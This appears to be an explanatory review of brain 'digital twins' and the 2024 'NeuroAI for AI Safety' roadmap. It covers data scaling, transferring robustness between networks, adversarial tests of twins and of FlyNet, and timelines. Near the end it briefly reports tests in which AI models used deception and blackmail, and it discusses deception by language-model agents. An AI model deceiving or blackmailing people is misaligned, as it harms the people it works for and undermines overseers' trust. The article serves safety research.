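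More data improved the models at every size the team compared. Increasing model size helped up to about 80 million parameters, but going to 300 million added almost nothing. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data is now the bottleneck. Language models developed differently because the internet supplied enough text for developers to keep getting better results from bigger networks.

This matters for Enigma's plans because its models have about a billion parameters. A lab can rent more computers, but each new session of brain data needs a mouse, surgery and time on a specialized microscope. Adding data also brings diminishing returns. For the 5-million-parameter model, about forty times as many sessions raised the correlation in the fourth column from 0.25 to 0.32. If each doubling of the data adds about the same amount, another gain of that size would take roughly 13,000 sessions. Larger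 models benefited more from extra data, so the real figure could be lower.

More varied data might help more than repeating the same experiment. Willeke and colleagues suspect that their videos and images weren't diverse enough, and the only behaviour they recorded was spontaneous running and eye movement. They also suggest that larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, by analogy with what they say happened in language models. However, their own curves show steady improvement without a sudden jump.

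### Does a twin that predicts neurons explain them?

Teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on brain foundation models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange about these models between Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, lead author of the roadmap that Tolias co-wrote. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

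The case for optimism starts with one core working for many mice. An essay in The Transmitter compares this to grammar and argues that if a model can learn from some brains and apply the result to others, neural activity must follow rules that the brains share. Wang's results on new mice fit this argument well. But the rules are spread across the core's weights, and knowing that they exist doesn't mean researchers can state them. Likewise, researchers can use a neuron's barcode, its 512 weights, to find out what it connects to without knowing what any of the 512 features means.

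Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, put Kenneth Harris's worry about opaque models more bluntly to The Brown Daily Herald (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Another essay in The Transmitter argues that understanding requires compressing data into something people can apply to a new problem, and cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. Vafa's team trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied the wrong law of gravity, and that law changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A twin could likewise predict neurons' responses by rules that the brain doesn't use.

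In 2024 Tolias said only that he hoped understanding would follow from prediction. *OmniMouse* lists the difficulty of interpreting large transformers among the limits on what biologists can learn from them. This is a problem for the safety argument, because the changes that make twins more accurate may also make them harder to understand. The 2025 twin has separate modules with known functions and a readout that can be written in one line, whereas the OmniMouse model mixes video, behaviour and neural activity in the same layers.

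The strongest answer to Pavlick is that a twin can be useful without being the explanation. Researchers can look for a pattern in the simulated responses, then test a simple hypothesis in an animal. Ding's wiring rule, which fits in one sentence, came from this kind of work. Mariya Toneva makes a similar case for AI systems in general in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026). Toneva accepts that developers didn't build these systems to explain the brain, but argues that scientists can learn from disturbing and modifying them. Work with the twins has so far produced a few separate findings about mouse vision, while Tolias's safety argument requires something closer to a general theory.

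The question about the body is also hard to settle with the existing twins. Normally an animal's movements change what it sees, which in turn affects how it moves. Wang's mice could run, but running didn't change the video, so the twin uses movement only as a clue to the mouse's state. If the visual cortex exists largely to guide action, a model of passive watching could predict its activity well and still leave much of its purpose unexplained.

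### From mice to people

Several groups are now building similar models of the human brain. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented a digital twin that predicts how people's brains respond to almost any sight or sound. On 2 November, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

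Daniel Yamins and Russell Poldrack are two of the project's leaders. It is unclear whether Tolias has a role, though he and his co-authors thanked Yamins in *OmniMouse* for discussions.

Researchers can't normally open a healthy person's skull to record single neurons, so the project will combine two methods that work from outside it. Functional MRI measures blood oxygenation and flow, which change when nearby neurons become active. The project's scanner can locate those changes to about a millimetre, but a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons, and the blood takes seconds to respond. The other method, magnetoencephalography, uses a wearable helmet to detect the magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical currents. It tracks activity from one millisecond to the next but locates it poorly (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

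The team hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will be more detailed than either. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis and suggests that the result could rival recordings from inside the brain. That will be difficult because many different patterns of activity among thousands of neurons would produce the same blood signal and nearly the same magnetic field, so the missing detail would have to come from the model's assumptions. Researchers could check those assumptions by comparing the model's predictions with direct recordings, which doctors sometimes make in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons.

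In the project's first experiments, human participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them in words. These abilities are much closer to what today's AI systems do than anything a mouse does while watching a screen, which gives human data a large advantage for Tolias's argument. However, the recordings will not show what individual neurons contribute to these abilities.

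## What the 2024 roadmap says digital twins could do for AI safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the roadmap of November 2024, examines in detail whether digital twins could make AI safer. Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation is its corresponding author, and Tolias is one of fifteen authors. The chapter on twins draws heavily on experiments from Tolias's laboratory, but Mineault and colleagues don't say who wrote which section, so its judgements can't be read as Tolias's personal position.

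The roadmap is mainly about future AI agents that act with little supervision. Its three safety goals come from a framework DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means a system responds safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means it does what people meant, rather than exploiting the literal wording of their instructions. Assurance means people can check whether it is working as intended, for instance through interpretability.

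Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals: reverse-engineering the senses, simulating whole animals with brains and bodies, simulating brains in biophysical detail, building AI on models of human cognition, fine-tuning AI on brain data, training AI through a curriculum modelled on evolution, inferring what the brain is trying to optimize, and using neuroscience methods to interpret AI. Only the proposal to reverse-engineer the senses depends on twins like Tolias's, and the roadmap's table lists it under robustness alone. Researchers would build a twin as robust as the animal, use interpretability tools to find out how it works, and build the same mechanism into AI. The twin would have to be accurate, robust and possible to explain.

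### How much recording an accurate twin needs

To estimate how much data an accurate twin needs, Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mice and macaques and fitted them with a curve:

FEVE = σ(a · log t + c)

FEVE is the share of a neuron's explainable variance that the model captures, and t is recording time. The slope a sets how quickly the model improves with more data, and c moves the curve left or right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The 2025 mouse twins typically reach a FEVE of about 42%.

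On the projected curve, a model would reach 80% after 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later visual area. A session with modern electrodes lasts three or four hours at most, so V4 would need recordings over several days. These are best-case figures, because the studies mostly used natural images and tested each model on pictures similar to its training set.

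The formula is easier to use when rearranged as odds, the share captured divided by the share missed:

FEVE / (1 − FEVE) = e^c · t^a

This assumes a natural logarithm. The methods section doesn't state the base, but it follows from the derivation in the appendix. For a simple linear model with N measurements, M weights and noise variance v, FEVE ≈ N / (N + M·v). The odds are then N / (M·v), so doubling the data doubles the odds. This matches the formula with a slope of 1 only if the logarithm is natural.

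"NeuroAI for AI Safety" then separates the readout, which belongs to one neuron, from the core that all the neurons share. Based on a 2021 mouse study by Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues, it estimates a slope, a, of 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. Doubling the odds, for example from 67% to 80%, takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. That is about 1.8 times as much for the readout and about 100 times as much for the core.

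The core matters more because it limits everything built on it. If a core can account for at most 70% of the explainable variance, recording more from one neuron won't take the twin past 70%. Core data is counted as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so laboratories can pool sessions and animals. The factor of 100 is only a rough guide because it comes from fitting five parameters to one study. A slope of 0.20 would reduce it to 32, and a slope of 0.10 would raise it to about 1,000. Still, OmniMouse's diminishing returns suggest that the problem is real.

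Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two or three hours with a new animal should be enough for good models of individual visual neurons if a rich shared core already exists. They consider human twins much more speculative.

### Copying a robust network

An accurate twin would help with robustness only if the robustness could be passed on. Mineault and colleagues tested this with an artificial "teacher" network in place of the brain, which they made robust through adversarial training. The task was MNIST-1D, a toy problem in which each handwritten digit is reduced to a list of 40 numbers. They then trained "student" networks of the same design. Some learned only from the teacher's labels, while others also had to match its representational similarities in three layers, much as the 2019 classifiers had to match those of mouse V1. The students were trained only on the teacher's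 responses to ordinary, non-adversarial examples.

With the smallest training set, students that had learned only from labels got 45% of adversarial examples right. Matching the teacher's representations raised this to 62%, and adversarial training without matching raised it to 68%. Combining the two added at most one more percentage point. By the roadmap's estimate, a developer could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power used for adversarial training.

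The 17-point gain shows that robustness can pass from one network to another through responses to ordinary inputs, which was not guaranteed. But the conditions were very favourable, and none of them holds for a mouse. The teacher network was known to be robust, had the same architecture as the student and did the same task, and the researchers could read all of its activity without error.

The team relaxed one of these conditions in a second simulation, on CIFAR-10 photographs, by adding noise to the teacher's activity. The gain shrank and eventually disappeared, even though the noise was never more than 10% of the size of the activity. The activity of real neurons varies far more than that. Twins are useful here because they can remove noise from recordings, as Tolias's group found in 2019.

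The roadmap concludes that these results indicate "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust AI. It describes an indirect path as more promising, in which understanding how brains form robust representations inspires new algorithms. It also criticizes earlier experiments for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended ones instead of the best existing defences. Some of the attacks were also very weak. In one experiment in the roadmap's table, using recordings from 188 macaque neurons raised accuracy under attack by 20.9 percentage points, but the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.001 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

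### The missing measurement

Mineault and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured how neurons respond to adversarial images. Without such data, a twin's predictions for these images are extrapolations, and nobody can tell whether a fragile twin is wrong or has correctly copied a fragile neuron. Mineault and colleagues recommend designing attacks on a twin, showing the altered images to the animal and retraining the twin on the animal's responses. They also call for large online experiments on what fools people.

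Guo and colleagues had already done this on a small scale in one monkey. Their smallest image changes disturbed the neurons 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second, so an experiment that stopped early would have made the neurons look much more robust than they were. The roadmap says that primates "are not sensitive to adversarial examples" and cites Guo and colleagues' paper among others, even though that paper's results suggest that primates are sensitive to them.

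Nobody appears to have published a direct adversarial test of a large twin alongside the animal it models. Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Beyond Single Neurons*. They trained a twin on the MICrONS recordings and broke down the combined activity of its V1 neurons into patterns, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. The contribution of the kth pattern fell off as 1/k^0.82 in the twin, more slowly than the roughly 1/k^1.04 seen in real mice looking at natural images.

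The difference matters because the lower-ranked patterns tend to carry fine detail. If their contribution falls off too slowly, a tiny change to an image can produce a large change in the response. In the idealized case of unlimited neurons, an exponent below 1 means that the response isn't continuous. The real mouse's responses fall just within the mathematical limit for smoothness, while the twin's fall outside it. Extra regularization during training brought the twin closer to the mouse. These results are good evidence that the twin is too sensitive, though Liscai and colleagues inferred this from the shape of the activity rather than by testing the twin with adversarial attacks.

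Other tests have found failures on unfamiliar images and differences inside the twins:

- Kasagi, Hieda and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization under Augmented Stimuli Reveals the Inductive Bias of Visual Cortex*, showed sharpened pictures to mice. Convolutional twins, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, mispredicted the neurons' responses, probably because they rely too much on fine detail. Models with a more suitable sensitivity to detail got the responses right.
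- Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight kinds of twin on the same mouse recordings. Two of them predicted neurons about equally well, with scores of 0.527 and 0.533, but a simple classifier could read the orientation of stripes from one with 78% accuracy and from the other with only 61%.
- In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, an attack designed for one model of the human brain often failed on another. That suggests the weaknesses came from the networks and not from the brain.

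Lima's result complicates the plan to reverse-engineer twins, because researchers who study a twin's internal workings may learn more about that network than about the mouse.

Copying the brain's wiring doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested FlyNet, a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. FlyNet had been trained to detect motion, without using neural recordings. The researchers tested whether it could detect that an approaching object was about to hit it. FlyNet handled flicker and random noise well, but its accuracy collapsed when they optimized the pattern on the object's surface to fool it. Similar networks without the fly's detailed wiring were more robust in almost every test.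 The wiring seemed to help mainly with efficiency.

The same experiment also supports the roadmap's indirect path. The adversarial patterns disrupted FlyNet much as reverse-phi does, an illusion in which reversing a moving pattern's contrast makes it seem to move backwards. Real flies and people both fall for this illusion. Garcia-Duran and colleagues traced both failures to one signal, the delayed correlation between neighbouring points in the image, and found that they could fool the model by optimizing that signal alone. Biologists can now test whether the same patterns fool a fly. If they do, biologists will have used the model to explain a weakness of brains rather than to find a strength that AI could copy.

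### Are people a good model for safe AI?

People fight wars, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, so an AI that resembled them might not be safe. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only the robustness of human perception and people's capacity to cooperate and to understand other minds.

Selective copying is plausible for vision. A network that detects edges as a mouse does won't also acquire the mouse's motives. It is harder for social abilities, because understanding what somebody believes is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them. Selective copying also requires researchers to know which mechanism produces which trait, and the roadmap describes this as still speculative for whole-brain models.

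The roadmap gives a different defence of simulating entire people. Such a simulation could inherit aggression and a desire for power, but it would only have to be safer than the other routes to very capable AI. That argument doesn't apply to sensory twins, which are meant to improve ordinary AI systems rather than replace them.

### What the visual cortex leaves out

Two of the roadmap's co-authors, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, argue that maps of the cortex leave out the circuits that matter most for alignment. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay published by the think tank IFP, they call the existing cubic-millimetre maps "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient". The missing circuits lie deeper in the brain and produce the reward signals that lead mammals to bond, play and care for their young.

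They worry that AI developers reward good behaviour without knowing what motives this creates. A model trained on people's approval might learn to act cooperatively the way a sociopath does. They cite tests in which AI models used deception and blackmail, and argue that a map of mammalian reward circuits could help developers design better motives.

Marblestone and Payne propose mapping five whole brains in five years for $150 million: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose these animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for example, while naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Wiring shared by all five brains might be basic to mammalian motivation, and differences might explain why some species cooperate more than others. Marblestone and Payne both lead organizations that develop this approach,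 as their essay discloses.

A wiring diagram would still leave much to work out. FlyNet used the fly's known connections but still had to be trained on a task to set its remaining parameters. Similarly, a map of a vole's reward circuits wouldn't show what each signal means to the vole, let alone how to write an equivalent for a language model. Mapping those circuits would at least provide data from the right part of the brain, which recordings from visual cortex can't.

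The same limitation applies to deception by language-model agents, a major worry for developers in 2026. A model can understand its input perfectly and still lie about it. In the roadmap's terms, deception is a failure of specification and assurance, while sensory twins are meant to improve robustness. Mineault and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks also work on language models and Go-playing programs, so a general theory of robustness could be useful outside vision. It might make a model harder to trick into misbehaving, but it wouldn't prevent deception that doesn't depend on an attack.

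Interpretability, which has its own chapter in the roadmap, is more relevant to deception. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying networks they can't fully observe, and AI researchers have borrowed some of their methods. But according to that chapter, AI may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, and the underexplored opportunity is to use AI's tools to study the brain. AI researchers can read and edit every connection in their networks, which no neuroscientist can do with a mouse. This weakens Tolias's claim that digital twins could supply the missing theory of AI, since a twin is harder to check than an AI network.

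### Safety or capability?

Better brain models might also make AI more powerful, as Tolias suggested when he spoke of "nuclear fuel". Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. They don't give a way to measure the balance, and the two are often hard to separate. A robot that copes with unfamiliar rooms is less likely to hurt somebody by mistake, but it is also a better product. The roadmap also lists learning from a few examples, which is a capability, among the benefits of fine-tuning AI on brain data.

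The danger from visual twins looks small for now, since a few points of robustness on small photographs won't make AI much more powerful. But data too weak to make AI more capable may also be too weak to make it safer. The danger would become serious if foundation models of the brain revealed how people learn so much from so little data, because companies would have strong reasons to use the discovery whether or not it improved safety.

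### Is there enough time?

The forecasters who wrote the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They may be wrong, but neuroscience works on a much longer timescale. The roadmap's main engineering projects have a seven-year horizon, ending in late 2031. Marblestone and Payne's first complete mouse brain would come two years after funding began.

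Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Over seven years, that number would grow about 2.5-fold with electrodes and about 20-fold with imaging. The computing power used for AI would grow at least 300-fold in the same period, based on an estimate they cite that it doubles every 6 to 10 months. If the core needs 100 times as much data to double its odds, growth in imaging alone would take more than ten years to supply it. Pooling data and spending more money would shorten this. Mineault and colleagues think a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years.

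AI may also speed up the analysis, but it can't do much to shorten the time needed to operate on an animal and record from it. If the forecasts are even roughly right, large twins will arrive too late to influence the first systems that outperform human researchers. They would matter mainly for later systems, or if people had chosen to slow AI development.

The measurement that the roadmap says is missing could take much less time. Guo and colleagues collected their data in six days of recording. A laboratory that already has a mouse twin and a working inception loop could alter images to fool the twin, show them to the mouse, and learn within weeks whether the two fail in the same way.
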